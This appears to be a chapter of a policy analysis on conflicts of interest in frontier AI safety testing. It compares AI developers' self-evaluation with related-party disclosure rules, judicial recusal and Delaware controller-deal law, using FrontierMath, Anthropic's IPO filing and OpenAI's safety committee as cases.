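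Developers also need accurate results for their own purposes, and they do publish unwelcome ones. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" that summer. It had earlier judged that Mythos 5 fell below the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It restricted access to some biology abilities in both Mythos 5 and 5.1, although it had found both below the threshold.

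These are stronger reasons for a developer to run the tests than for it to set the budget, choose among the scores and decide when it has tested enough. An outsider could make many of those decisions without having the model's weights, or could work inside the company as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic had Dyno grade the RNA problem and still finished the test before release.

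## Disclosure of dealings with related parties

People who cannot repeat a developer's tests can still judge how far to trust them if they know who set the threshold, who paid for the testing and who gains from the result. Accounting standards and securities laws already make companies disclose similar information about their financial dealings with related parties, the people and companies close enough to them that a deal may not be at arm's length. The rules do not ban such deals. A company that rents its offices from its chief executive's sister at twice the market price satisfies a disclosure rule by telling its investors, who then decide what to do about it.

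### How a disclosure rule works

A disclosure rule must first define who counts as related. Companies in most countries outside the United States follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Under the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 24 Related Party Disclosures*, or IAS 24, people are related to a company if they control it, have significant influence over it or belong to its senior management. Their close relatives are related to it too. Significant influence means the power to take part in a company's financial and operating decisions without controlling them. Another company is related if it belongs to the same group, if either company has significant influence over the other, or if a related person controls it. Whoever prepares the accounts must consider "the substance of the relationship and not merely the legal form". A lender, supplier or large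 customer is not related just because the company depends on it.

American securities law identifies related persons by a list. Item 404 of Regulation S-K (eCFR, *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*) covers directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of a class of the company's voting shares, and the immediate families of all these people, including in-laws and most people who share their household. A list is easier to apply than a test of influence, but it also makes it easier to arrange dealings that fall outside the rule.

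Under IAS 24, a company must disclose the nature of its relationship with a related party, the amounts of their transactions, and any outstanding balances and commitments, with their terms. This applies even if neither side charged the other. The company may say that the terms match those of an arm's-length deal only if it can substantiate the claim.

Item 404 covers any transaction above $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest, and the company must disclose the person's name and the approximate dollar value of the interest. The company must also describe its policy for approving such transactions and identify any that the policy did not cover or that breached it. A company that exempts its chairman from the policy therefore has to tell investors. Anthropic has similarly committed to report noteworthy deviations from its safeguards, but it decides which deviations are noteworthy.

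These reports go to investors. IAS 24 disclosures appear in the notes to the accounts, which an auditor examines. Item 404 disclosures usually appear in other parts of a company's filings, which the auditor does not audit in the same way. To prepare them, the company relies largely on questionnaires that its directors and officers fill in about themselves. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can review the filing and punish omissions. In 2023 it fined the ride-hailing company Lyft $10 million for not disclosing that a director had earned millions of dollars by arranging a large private sale of Lyft shares before the company went public. Securities Law Blog's *Related Party Transactions* (2024) treats the case as a reminder that the SEC reads Item 404 broadly.

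### Enron's partnerships

The energy trader Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001, had disclosed some of its related-party dealings and structured others so that it would not have to disclose them. A committee of its board, led by the law professor William Powers, reconstructed both kinds in a report published in February 2002.

In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out its partner in an investment fund without bringing the fund's debts onto its own books. It set up a partnership called Chewco to make the purchase. Andrew Fastow, soon to be Enron's chief financial officer, wanted to run Chewco, but Enron would then have had to disclose his role to shareholders. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow, ran it instead. The disclosure rule did not cover Kopper because he was not senior enough, although Fastow had a strong influence over his career.

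Accounting rules at the time also let a company leave such a partnership off its books if an independent investor controlled it and had put in at least 3% of its capital. Chewco failed even that test, because part of the supposed outside money depended on Enron. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, adding Chewco and the fund reduced its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by about $400 million.

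Fastow ran two later partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, and Enron reported its dealings with them. It described them in the notes to its accounts as partnerships "whose general partner's managing member is a senior officer of Enron", without naming Fastow, and claimed that the terms were reasonable compared with what outsiders would have offered. Enron named Fastow in its proxy statements, the documents sent to shareholders before a vote, but did not disclose what he earned from the partnerships. Item 404 then required companies to disclose that figure only "where practicable", and Enron decided that doing so was not practicable. The Powers committee put Fastow's gain at $30 million or more.

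Enron exploited a formal criterion in each case, avoiding a rule about executive officers by using a subordinate and a rule about outside capital by making the capital look as if it came from outside. Investors needed to know who could tell Chewco what to do, and a definition of related parties based on control and influence would require companies to disclose that. Applying such a definition takes more judgment, which a company can also abuse, but a company can't escape the definition merely by changing a job title. The problem with LJM was different because Enron did file a disclosure, but readers couldn't work out from it who had gained or how much.

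### Evidence on whether disclosure works

Simeon Djankov, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer compared the rules of 72 countries in "The law and economics of self-dealing" (2008) by describing the same deal to law firms in each. In the deal, a Mr James owns 60% of one company and 90% of another, and wants the first to buy trucks from the second at a price equal to a tenth of the first company's assets. Each dollar of overpayment costs him 60 cents through his stake in the buyer and brings him 90 cents through his stake in the seller, so he gains 30 cents at the expense of the buyer's other shareholders.

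The lawyers explained what the law in force in 2003 required before and after the deal. The economists used their answers to build an index from 0 to 1. It gives equal weight to four factors: required approval by shareholders without a stake in the deal, disclosure beforehand, disclosure in later reports, and how easily a minority shareholder can prove wrongdoing in court. Britain scored 0.95, the United States 0.65 and Germany 0.28.

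Countries with higher scores tended to have larger stock markets relative to their economies. The economists measured fines and prison terms separately and found no comparable link. They interpreted these results to mean that in successful markets, shareholders have the information they need and the power to use it, by voting or suing.

The study can't show that disclosure alone has much effect, because the index combines it with approval and lawsuits. It also can't establish causation. A country with a large stock market has many investors who will lobby for protection, so the market may have led to the rules. Common-law countries scored higher on average, but they also differ from others in their courts and history, among other things. The economists controlled for several such differences, but 72 countries are too few to rule out all of them. The index also measures how the law as written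 applies to one deal, so it captures little about enforcement.

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of disclosure, but they are artificial. In "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and received a suggested value from an adviser who could study it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. In one version, the estimators learned about this conflict of interest.

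| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their advice by $4.00. Estimators discounted the advice by $6.02 instead of $3.35, but the extra $2.67 did not offset the increase, so disclosure left estimators worse off and advisers better off. Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and that they may feel free to exaggerate once they have warned the other person.

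The advisers in that experiment could not get rid of their conflict, but in "Nothing to Declare" (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose between an incentive that rewarded good advice and one that rewarded biased advice. More advisers avoided the conflict when they knew that recipients would learn about it. The effect also appeared when disclosure was voluntary, since advisers without a conflict could advertise that fact.

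The two experiments are compatible, and together they suggest that disclosure would help with AI when a developer can avoid the conflict. A developer that tests its own model can't avoid a conflict unless it has someone else do the testing. Disclosing that conflict may make its staff less careful, if they feel that readers have had fair warning. But a developer can decide against buying secret access to a benchmark or lowering a threshold a week before a release, and it may do so if it knows it would have to report these actions. Both experiments involved strangers playing for small sums, so they can't show how large either effect would be in a company with its reputation and billions of dollars at stake.

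### FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them; no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI revised its FrontierMath paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark's creation. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a post on LessWrong drew attention to the acknowledgement and said that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

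Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had prevented the group from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions but had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that the group was holding back the solutions to 50 as an independent check.

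Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10%, but this version differed from the one tested earlier and used less computation, and the set of problems had also changed. The lower score therefore does not prove that the earlier one was inflated. The harm was that readers in December took o3's score for a result on an independent test, when OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers.

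Ordinary related-party rules would not have required anyone to report this, because OpenAI was Epoch AI's customer and IAS 24 excludes customers whose only tie is economic dependence. A disclosure rule for AI testing would have to set a deadline and cover anyone who pays for a test, owns it or sees its answers in advance, whether or not money has given them control. In December, a disclosure would have been much more useful in the announcement of the score than in the acknowledgements of a revised paper.

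### Anthropic's investors and suppliers

Anthropic had to disclose far more about its finances when it sold shares to the public in 2026. Until then, outsiders had pieced together who owned it. In June, Fortune (2026) could only estimate Amazon's stake, in the mid-to-high teens of percent, and knew Google's, roughly 14%, from court documents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, followed on October 26. The offering closed on November 20 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026).

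In an amended version of the filing, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the offering and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). It also wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year came from sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces.

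Some of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June, while Anthropic had committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud service by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic's commitment to Google is at least $121.3 billion. The chipmaker Broadcom rents chips to Anthropic and will accept up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes in place of cash, according to contracts attached to the filing and described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Three makers of memory chips, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, also joined Anthropic's funding round in May. GIC (2026), one of the lead investors, presented their participation as a way to help Anthropic expand its computing capacity. By November, the filing put Anthropic's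 total computing commitments at $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Yet Amazon and Google do not appear in the sections on related parties. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that those sections cover holders of voting shares, while the two companies hold Class N shares, which generally have no vote. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon is more than 900,000 times Item 404's $120,000 threshold, but the size of a deal doesn't matter if the other party is not a related person. The information is still public, in the risk factors, the notes and the exhibits. Item 404 would have put it in one place and added an account of who had to approve the deals and whether anyone bypassed that process.

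Nonvoting shares are not a trick like Chewco, because they do reduce the holder's power. Amazon cannot vote for Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic has good reasons to want its suppliers to have less say. IAS 24 does not apply to Anthropic, which uses American accounting rules, and it is not obvious what the result would be if it did. A companion standard presumes that a company with less than 20% of the votes lacks significant influence, but treats large transactions between the two companies as evidence of influence. Under a test of substance, Anthropic would at least have had to consider whether a company that supplies its computers, sells its products and owns a seventh of it has influence without votes.

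According to Rijo, the contracts also let Google tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If Anthropic delays a dangerous model, it loses sales, and if it then misses a target, it could lose funding as well. That would raise G, the gain from breaking a safety rule, above the value of the delayed sales. Outsiders cannot estimate by how much, because Anthropic blacked out the targets under an SEC rule that lets a company withhold terms it treats as confidential and not material. Securities law exists to protect investors, and the targets may well be immaterial to someone deciding whether to buy shares, but they would help a person judge how firmly Anthropic would keep a promise to pause.

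Readers can check such a filing against what the other parties report. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's November prospectus with its partners' filings for the year and counted 18 ties, of which only four appeared by name on both sides. Google's parent, Alphabet, called its counterparty "a private company". Amazon named Anthropic but valued its convertible notes at $146.2 billion at the end of September, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, since the two companies use different valuation methods and a borrower's figure reflects its own credit. But the gap shows how much room for judgment remains even when audited companies report under detailed rules.

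### OpenAI's executives

Much less is on the official record about OpenAI. It filed confidentially for a share offering, and Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected this to bring closer scrutiny of its related-party dealings and of the investments of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, reported that the company put the listing on hold in September and that Altman said it wanted to prioritise safety and alignment. A private company doesn't have to publish a prospectus, so whatever OpenAI's reason for waiting, the delay also postponed the disclosures a prospectus would contain.

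Some of the contents have become public through leaks and court documents. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile article that relays reports by The Information and The Wall Street Journal, puts payments to related parties at 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026. Related parties received 72% of what OpenAI spent on running its models, and much of that went to companies such as Microsoft that are both investors and suppliers. If those figures are right, OpenAI's related-party sections cover a kind of supplier that Anthropic's leave out.

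Altman owns no OpenAI shares, and he said in an interview about the company's mission that if its share price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He does own stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI. Wallstreetcn reports that at least ten companies in which he had invested heavily had become OpenAI's partners or were negotiating with it. They include the chipmaker Cerebras, the longevity company Retro Biosciences, where his stake was worth $258 million in December 2025, and the fusion company Helion. OpenAI signed a non-binding agreement to buy power from Helion in 2024. Wallstreetcn also reports that Altman asked OpenAI to invest $500 million in Helion and dropped the idea after colleagues objected.

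Item 404 would treat these holdings very differently. A June 2026 funding round valued Helion at $15.5 billion and Altman's stake at $4.1 billion or more, about 26% of the company. If OpenAI were public, it would probably have to report a large power purchase from Helion. But Item 404 ignores an interest that arises only from owning less than 10% of the other company, with all related persons' shares combined. An executive with 9% of a $20 billion chipmaker would have $1.8 billion at stake, and the exclusion would still apply. Although percentage ownership is a reasonable measure of the executive's influence over the chipmaker, it is a poor measure of how much they want it to win the contract.

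None of these holdings gives Altman a direct reason to release an unsafe model. They bear on whom OpenAI buys from and how fast it expands, which affect safety only indirectly. His lack of OpenAI shares probably weakens one motive to put revenue first, but his other holdings still give him a financial interest in what OpenAI does.

### Metrics the discloser chooses

No disclosure rule covers some of the information most relevant to safety, so developers publish it on their own terms. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic announced three measures of AI development, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the measures track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee autonomous AI agents, and how the company divides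 its computing power among uses. Anthropic argued that developers should "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows".

The measures are well chosen. Whether AI leads research or only assists with it bears directly on Anthropic's own threshold for automated research, which it had found hard to apply. Wheatley notes that Anthropic also described its methods in detail so that other developers could use them. Anthropic pointed out that computing power is among the easiest inputs to AI research to verify, so an outsider might one day check that figure against electricity use or chip purchases.

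But Anthropic decided what to measure, how to define it and when to publish. It may have had good commercial or security reasons to publish these measures a month after redacting others from its August Risk Report, but readers can't tell whether the published ones are typical. A developer that tracks 30 indicators and publishes three can pick favorable results, much as one that tests 30 versions of a model can publish only the best score. It can also stop publishing an indicator that turns unfavorable, and no rule requires it to explain why.

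A voluntary disclosure is more useful when the developer can't easily withdraw it. Anthropic could commit to a fixed set of measures for a set period, such as two years, report them on fixed dates and let an outsider inspect the underlying records. If several developers defined the measures the same way, a company that dropped one would also stand out. These disclosures would not reveal who at Anthropic had approved an exception to a safety rule, because the measures describe the progress of AI, not the conduct of the company's leaders.

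### A related-party note for a safety framework

A short note could supply that missing information. The example below is for Halden Labs, the invented laboratory whose parent, Halden Group, also owns Halden Cloud. Halden Labs would publish the note with each new model's safety report, before the model is released. Northgate, a chip supplier, and Corvid, an outside tester, are also invented.

| Item | Entry |
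|---|---|
| Entities covered | Halden Labs; Halden Cloud, which uses the model to run its data centres. |
| Entities left out | Halden Group, which has no copy of the model. Northgate, which owns 9% of Halden Labs in nonvoting shares and has a copy for testing chips. |
| Who set the thresholds | Biology: the chief executive, on March 3, before training began. Cyber: the chief executive, who raised the threshold from 60 to 70 on August 20, nine days after the model scored 62. |
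| Who tested | Halden Labs ran 11 of the 14 tests. Corvid ran three, over ten days, on a version without safeguards. |
| Who paid | Halden Labs paid Corvid $400,000, which is 15% of Corvid's annual revenue. Northgate paid for the cyber test, and Halden Labs saw its questions in advance. |
| Waivers | One. The chief executive let Halden Cloud use the model for 21 days before monitoring was ready. This saved Halden Cloud about $6 million. |
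| Who checked this note | Halden Labs' auditor compared it with contracts, payments and the log of threshold changes, but did not inspect Northgate's copy. |

The note shows that Northgate, which has an interest in Halden Labs, has a copy of the model that the framework does not cover, and that the chief executive changed the threshold after learning the score. Readers of the safety report alone would see only that the model scored 62 against a threshold of 70. Nothing in the note is necessarily improper, since the cyber test may have been too sensitive and Northgate may handle its copy with great care.

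The note's definition of a related party is deliberately wider than those in IAS 24 and Item 404. It includes anyone who has the model, influences a test or gains from its result, so it covers a supplier without votes and a customer who pays for a benchmark. The note sets no minimum amount of money, because a free early look at the questions can matter more than a large fee. In exchange, it excludes dealings unrelated to safety, so Halden Labs would not have to report that it rents an office from its parent.

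Every row needs an entry, even if the entry is "none". If Halden Labs could leave out the row on waivers, a reader would not know whether it had granted none or chosen not to report them. If it writes "none" and that is false, an auditor, an employee or a court can act on the false statement. The disclosure also needs to include amounts. Enron's shareholders learned that a senior officer ran the partnerships, but not how much that officer, Andrew Fastow, earned from them. Without the $6 million figure, Halden Cloud's 21 days would look like a technicality.

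The note would take a developer little work to prepare, but some entries could be sensitive. Listing who holds copies of a model could help a thief, so Halden Labs might give Northgate's name to a regulator and publish only that a minority shareholder has a copy. Separately, evaluators need some protection against the developer that hired them cutting their findings. A developer could also hide the important entry among dozens of trivial ones. Limiting the note to half a page, with supporting detail elsewhere, makes this harder.

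The effect Sah and Loewenstein found is the best reason to expect the note to change anything. Halden Labs' chief executive can't avoid the conflict of interest that comes with running the company, but could avoid the entry about August 20 by leaving the threshold alone until the next model. Some chief executives would rather wait than explain the date, though others would publish the entry and change the threshold anyway.

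For those others, much depends on whether readers can act on what they learn. The invented company in the first section kept its testing in-house. It stood to gain $100 million from a breach and to lose $400 million if outsiders detected the breach and acted on it, which had a 0.1 chance of happening. Suppose outsiders learn of a breach half the time and then act on it one time in five. If a note ensured that they always learned of it, the chance would double to 0.2 and the expected loss would rise to $80 million, still less than the gain. If there were no note but outsiders could act on half the breaches they learned of, the expected loss would be $100 million, equal to the gain. With both changes, it would be $200 million, and the company would keep the rule.

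## Recusal and approval by people with no stake

Unlike disclosure, recusal takes a decision away from the person who has the conflict of interest and gives it to somebody else. Courts have long required recusal of judges, and company law has adapted it for directors and dominant shareholders, who often can't withdraw entirely because they are the other party to the deal.

### No one may judge their own cause

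In 1606 the London College of Physicians fined Thomas Bonham, a doctor, for practising in the city without its licence. When he kept practising, the College's censors jailed him, and he sued for false imprisonment. Edward Coke, chief justice of the Court of Common Pleas, ruled for him in *Dr Bonham's Case* in 1610. One of Coke's reasons was that the College kept half of each fine for unlicensed practice, so the censors were judging cases in which they were also a party. Coke added that the common law could void an act of Parliament that went against common right and reason. English courts later gave up that claim but kept the rule that no one may judge their own case.

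The US Supreme Court made the maxim a constitutional requirement in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). The mayor of an Ohio village had tried Ed Tumey for possessing alcohol during Prohibition and fined him $100. The mayor received $12 in costs that he would not have received if he had acquitted Tumey, and the village kept part of the fine. The Court overturned the conviction because this arrangement offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge", without asking whether the mayor had been biased.

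In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the Supreme Court extended the principle to a judge who had no money at stake. After a West Virginia jury ordered Massey to pay $50 million, its chief executive spent $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to the state's highest court. That was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent combined. Benjamin refused to step aside and voted with a 3–2 majority to overturn the verdict. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the risk of bias was too high for him to sit. In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts listed 40 questions that the majority had left open, such as how much spending is too much. Those are fair questions, but a rule that covered only direct payments would have let a party help choose the judge in its own case.

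### Two American statutes

Congress has written the principle into separate laws for judges and executive officials. Under 28 U.S.C. 455, a federal judge must withdraw from any case in which someone might reasonably question her impartiality. She must also withdraw if she knows that she, her spouse or a minor child at home has a financial interest in a party, "however small". Shares held through a mutual fund generally don't count.

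A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, forbids an executive official to take a personal and substantial part in a particular matter that would affect his own finances or those of his spouse, minor child, business partner, outside employer or anyone with whom he is negotiating a job. Regulations exempt interests too small to matter, including up to $15,000 in the shares of listed companies. An official with $10,000 in a listed company can therefore often work on its application, even though a single share would disqualify a judge from hearing the company's case.

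A judge usually decides for herself whether she must withdraw, although a higher court can review her decision. No higher court can review a Supreme Court justice's decision, so each justice in effect has the final say on his or her own conflicts. An executive official who wrongly decides not to withdraw risks prosecution under the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, so he has good reason to ask an ethics officer first. But the statute's definitions exclude the president, the vice president, members of Congress and federal judges, which makes it a partly self-exempting rule.

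Neither law lets people waive their own conflicts of interest. The parties to a case may accept a judge whose impartiality is merely open to question if she first discloses the reason on the record. They can't waive a financial interest. An executive official needs written permission in advance from the person who appointed him, and that person must first find that the interest is unlikely to affect his work. The public can request a copy of the waiver. Anthropic, by contrast, needs no outsider's permission to depart from the safeguards in a Risk Report.

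### When every judge has a stake

In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges sued the government over four years in which Congress had cancelled or reduced their automatic pay rises. The Constitution forbids reducing a federal judge's pay. Every federal judge who could hear the case stood to gain from a ruling for the plaintiffs. The Supreme Court heard it anyway under the rule of necessity, which lets an interested judge sit if the case could not otherwise be heard. The Court traced the rule to 1430, when English judges allowed the chancellor of Oxford to hear a case he was a party to because the law provided no substitute. The Court ruled for the federal judges on two of the four years and against them on the other two.

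Developers similarly argue that they must judge their own models until some outside body exists to do it. That argument was strong in 2023, when few outsiders could have done the job. But the rule of necessity applies only when no substitute is available. The judges in *Will* couldn't create one, because the Constitution reserves such cases for judges whose pay it protects. A developer can set up an independent committee with a binding vote, as OpenAI has partly done, so it can plead necessity only for decisions that no such committee could make competently or in time.

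### Vermeule's objection

Adrian Vermeule, who also wrote the theory of veil-of-ignorance rules, argued against the maxim that no one should judge their own cause in "Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa" (*Yale Law Journal*, 2012). He pointed out that American public law breaks it constantly, often for good reason. Congress sets its own pay, each chamber judges disputes over its members' elections, and many agencies both bring cases and decide them. Vermeule saw impartiality as one good among several. Having outsiders judge an institution reduces its independence, and the outsiders may know less and have interests of their own. He thought the designers of institutions should weigh these costs case by case and sometimes let people judge their own cause.

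Recusal can exclude the people who know the most about a decision. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, asks panels of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve a drug, and many of the best-informed experts have worked for drug companies. In a 2014 study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined votes by about 1,400 panel members over 15 years. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members with no ties. Among those who sat on that company's advisory board, the figure was 84%. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such tendency.

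The study doesn't show which votes were right, and an expert who believes in a drug may be more likely to work for its maker. Still, the study suggests that the agency could exclude the most compromised experts and keep most of the expertise. Vermeule's point about knowledge is also weaker when the person who knows most can give evidence without voting. An engineer at a developer can explain a test result to a committee and answer its questions.

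His point about independence is harder to answer. If a government agency could veto every model, a president might use the veto to punish a company for its politics or to make it remove restrictions that the military disliked. That risk is a good reason to choose the outside body carefully and limit what it decides. It doesn't justify leaving the decision with the developer's chief executive, because an independent board committee could decide and the developer would still be independent of government.

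### Conflicted deals in Delaware

Company law already combines inside knowledge with outside consent. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both incorporated in Delaware, as are most large American companies. Delaware's courts normally apply the business judgment rule, which means they presume that directors acted faithfully and rarely second-guess them. The courts are much stricter about a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder, because both groups that would usually approve it are compromised. The directors are compromised because the controller can remove them and elect new ones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

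Under the strict standard, called entire fairness, the controller must prove that both the price and the process that produced it were fair. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court traced how controllers learned to soften this standard. In 1983 the court told directors on both sides of a deal that there was "no 'safe harbor' for such divided loyalties in Delaware". In 1985 it held that if an informed majority of the minority shareholders approved a merger, the plaintiff would have to prove the merger unfair. In 1994 it gave the same effect to approval by an independent committee of directors. But shifting the burden of proof helped controllers little, because judges could seldom dismiss a fairness case early and the company still faced an expensive trial.

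*Kahn v. M & F Worldwide* (2014) offered controllers a way out of the trial. Ronald Perelman's holding company owned 43% of M & F Worldwide and offered to buy the rest at $24 a share. It promised at the outset not to proceed without the approval of both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. The committee negotiated the price up to $25, and about 65% of the other shares voted in favor. The court held that the business judgment rule applied to such a deal if it met six conditions:

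- The controller makes the deal depend on both approvals.
- The committee is independent.
- The committee can choose its own advisers and "say no definitively".
- The committee takes proper care in negotiating the price.
- The minority shareholders know the relevant facts when they vote.
- Nobody coerces them.

Together, the two approvals imitate a bargain between strangers. The committee can study the deal closely and negotiate, but its members may be too friendly with the controller, so the deal also needs approval from the minority shareholders, who can't negotiate but have their own money at stake. The controller has to promise both approvals early because it might otherwise offer the shareholder vote late in the negotiation in exchange for a lower price. In *Match* (2024), the court extended the double requirement from buyouts to other deals in which a controller gains something the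 other shareholders don't.

### One approval instead of two

The state legislature relaxed the rule less than a year later. Senate Bill 21, which the governor signed on March 25, 2025, amended section 144 of Delaware's General Corporation Law. A court may no longer block a deal with a controlling shareholder, or award damages over it, if a qualifying committee approved it, the disinterested shareholders approved it, or the deal was fair. Only a deal that takes the company private still needs both approvals, unless it is proven fair.

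Clearway Energy bought an interest in an Idaho wind project from its majority shareholder, in a deal originally priced at $107 million that closed at $117 million. The Delaware Court of Chancery, in *Chancery Court of Delaware Granted Certification of Questions of Law* (2025), recorded as undisputed that a committee approved the deal, the shareholders did not vote on it, and the parties completed it in April 2024. Clearway's board had determined that the committee's members were independent under stock exchange rules. Six weeks after the governor signed the new law, a shareholder, Thomas Rutledge, sued, alleging that Clearway had overpaid.

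| Approval obtained | Before SB 21 | After SB 21 |
|---|---|---|
| None | The controller must prove that the deal was fair | The controller is protected only if the deal was fair |
| Committee only, as at Clearway | Rutledge must prove that the deal was unfair, but he probably gets a trial | The controller is protected if the committee met the statute's conditions |
| Minority shareholders only | As for a committee | The controller is protected if the vote was informed and uncoerced |
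| Both | The business judgment rule applies | The controller is protected |

Under the old rule, Clearway's controller faced a trial over the price even with the committee's approval. The new rule ends the case, even if the price was too high, as long as the judge finds that the committee had at least two members, had been given the power by the board to negotiate and reject the deal, and acted in good faith and without gross negligence.

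Requiring a second approval can stop many of the bad deals that a single approval would let through. Suppose a committee and a shareholder vote would each approve 40% of bad deals, and that they make their mistakes independently. Then 40% of bad deals get through if one approval is enough, but only 16% if both are required. Requiring both also blocks more good deals. If each body approves 90% of good deals, only 81% get through. The second approval adds less protection if the same people influence both bodies, because the two will then tend to make the same mistakes.

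SB 21 also made each approval easier to obtain. Minority shareholders can now approve a deal with a majority of the votes they cast, rather than a majority of all the shares they own. If they own 100 million shares and vote 60 million, just over 30 million votes can now approve a deal that used to need more than 50 million. A conflicted board may decide which of its directors are disinterested, and in a listed company courts presume the board is right if those directors meet the exchange's independence criteria. Under the statute, a shareholder with less than a third of the votes generally isn't a controller unless it can choose most of the board. Courts could previously find that a smaller shareholder controlled the company in practice.

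Delaware had its own stake in the change because it earns much of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) notes that many people saw SB 21 as an effort to win back companies considering leaving the state. A legislature that loosens a rule because the people bound by it may leave faces much the same pressure as a developer that loosens one because a rival is catching up.

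Rutledge argued that the law unconstitutionally stripped the Court of Chancery of its power to do justice in such cases, and that it could not extinguish claims over past deals. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026. It presumed the statute valid, as it does with any legislation, and did not decide whether the old protection was better policy. The law therefore covers the 2024 deal, and the controller benefits from a looser standard that did not exist when it made the deal, which is the reverse of a delayed-effect rule. Rutledge can still argue in the lower court that the committee did not meet the statute's conditions.

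### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who therefore helped oversee the safety of models he wanted to release. He left the committee that September. The remaining members were Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who became chair; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. The same four people were members when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

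The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged that restructuring because it converted a nonprofit's business into a more conventional company. They agreed not to oppose it in exchange for conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The committee became part of the Foundation's board, with authority to halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see its papers. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

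These conditions go further than anything in the Preparedness Framework. The committee can stop a release even if the thresholds allow it, so this safeguard doesn't depend on OpenAI having set the thresholds well. OpenAI also can't quietly drop the conditions, because it made the commitment to two state officials who can sue.

The members are more disinterested than Altman was, but not completely. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, a security company that has tested OpenAI's models, and Quora sells access to those models through its app Poe. Neither tie gives them an obvious reason to approve a particular release. At the time of the restructuring, three of the four also sat on the company's board, and the Foundation held a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth around $130 billion. That stake pays for the Foundation's charitable work, so a long pause would cost the Foundation money even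 if the committee's members lost nothing themselves. This conflict is weaker than a personal one, but it resembles the one in *Tumey*, where both the mayor and the village's budget gained from convictions.

Kolter's training makes the committee better informed than most boards, and it can ask the company's staff for evidence, but it still depends on that staff to run and explain the tests. Under *M & F Worldwide*, a committee had to be free to choose its own advisers. OpenAI's committee would be more credible if it hired its own testers and disclosed that it had done so.

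It is unclear whether the committee would refuse a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI presented the Astra pause of August 2026 as the company's own decision, so the pause isn't evidence that the committee refused.

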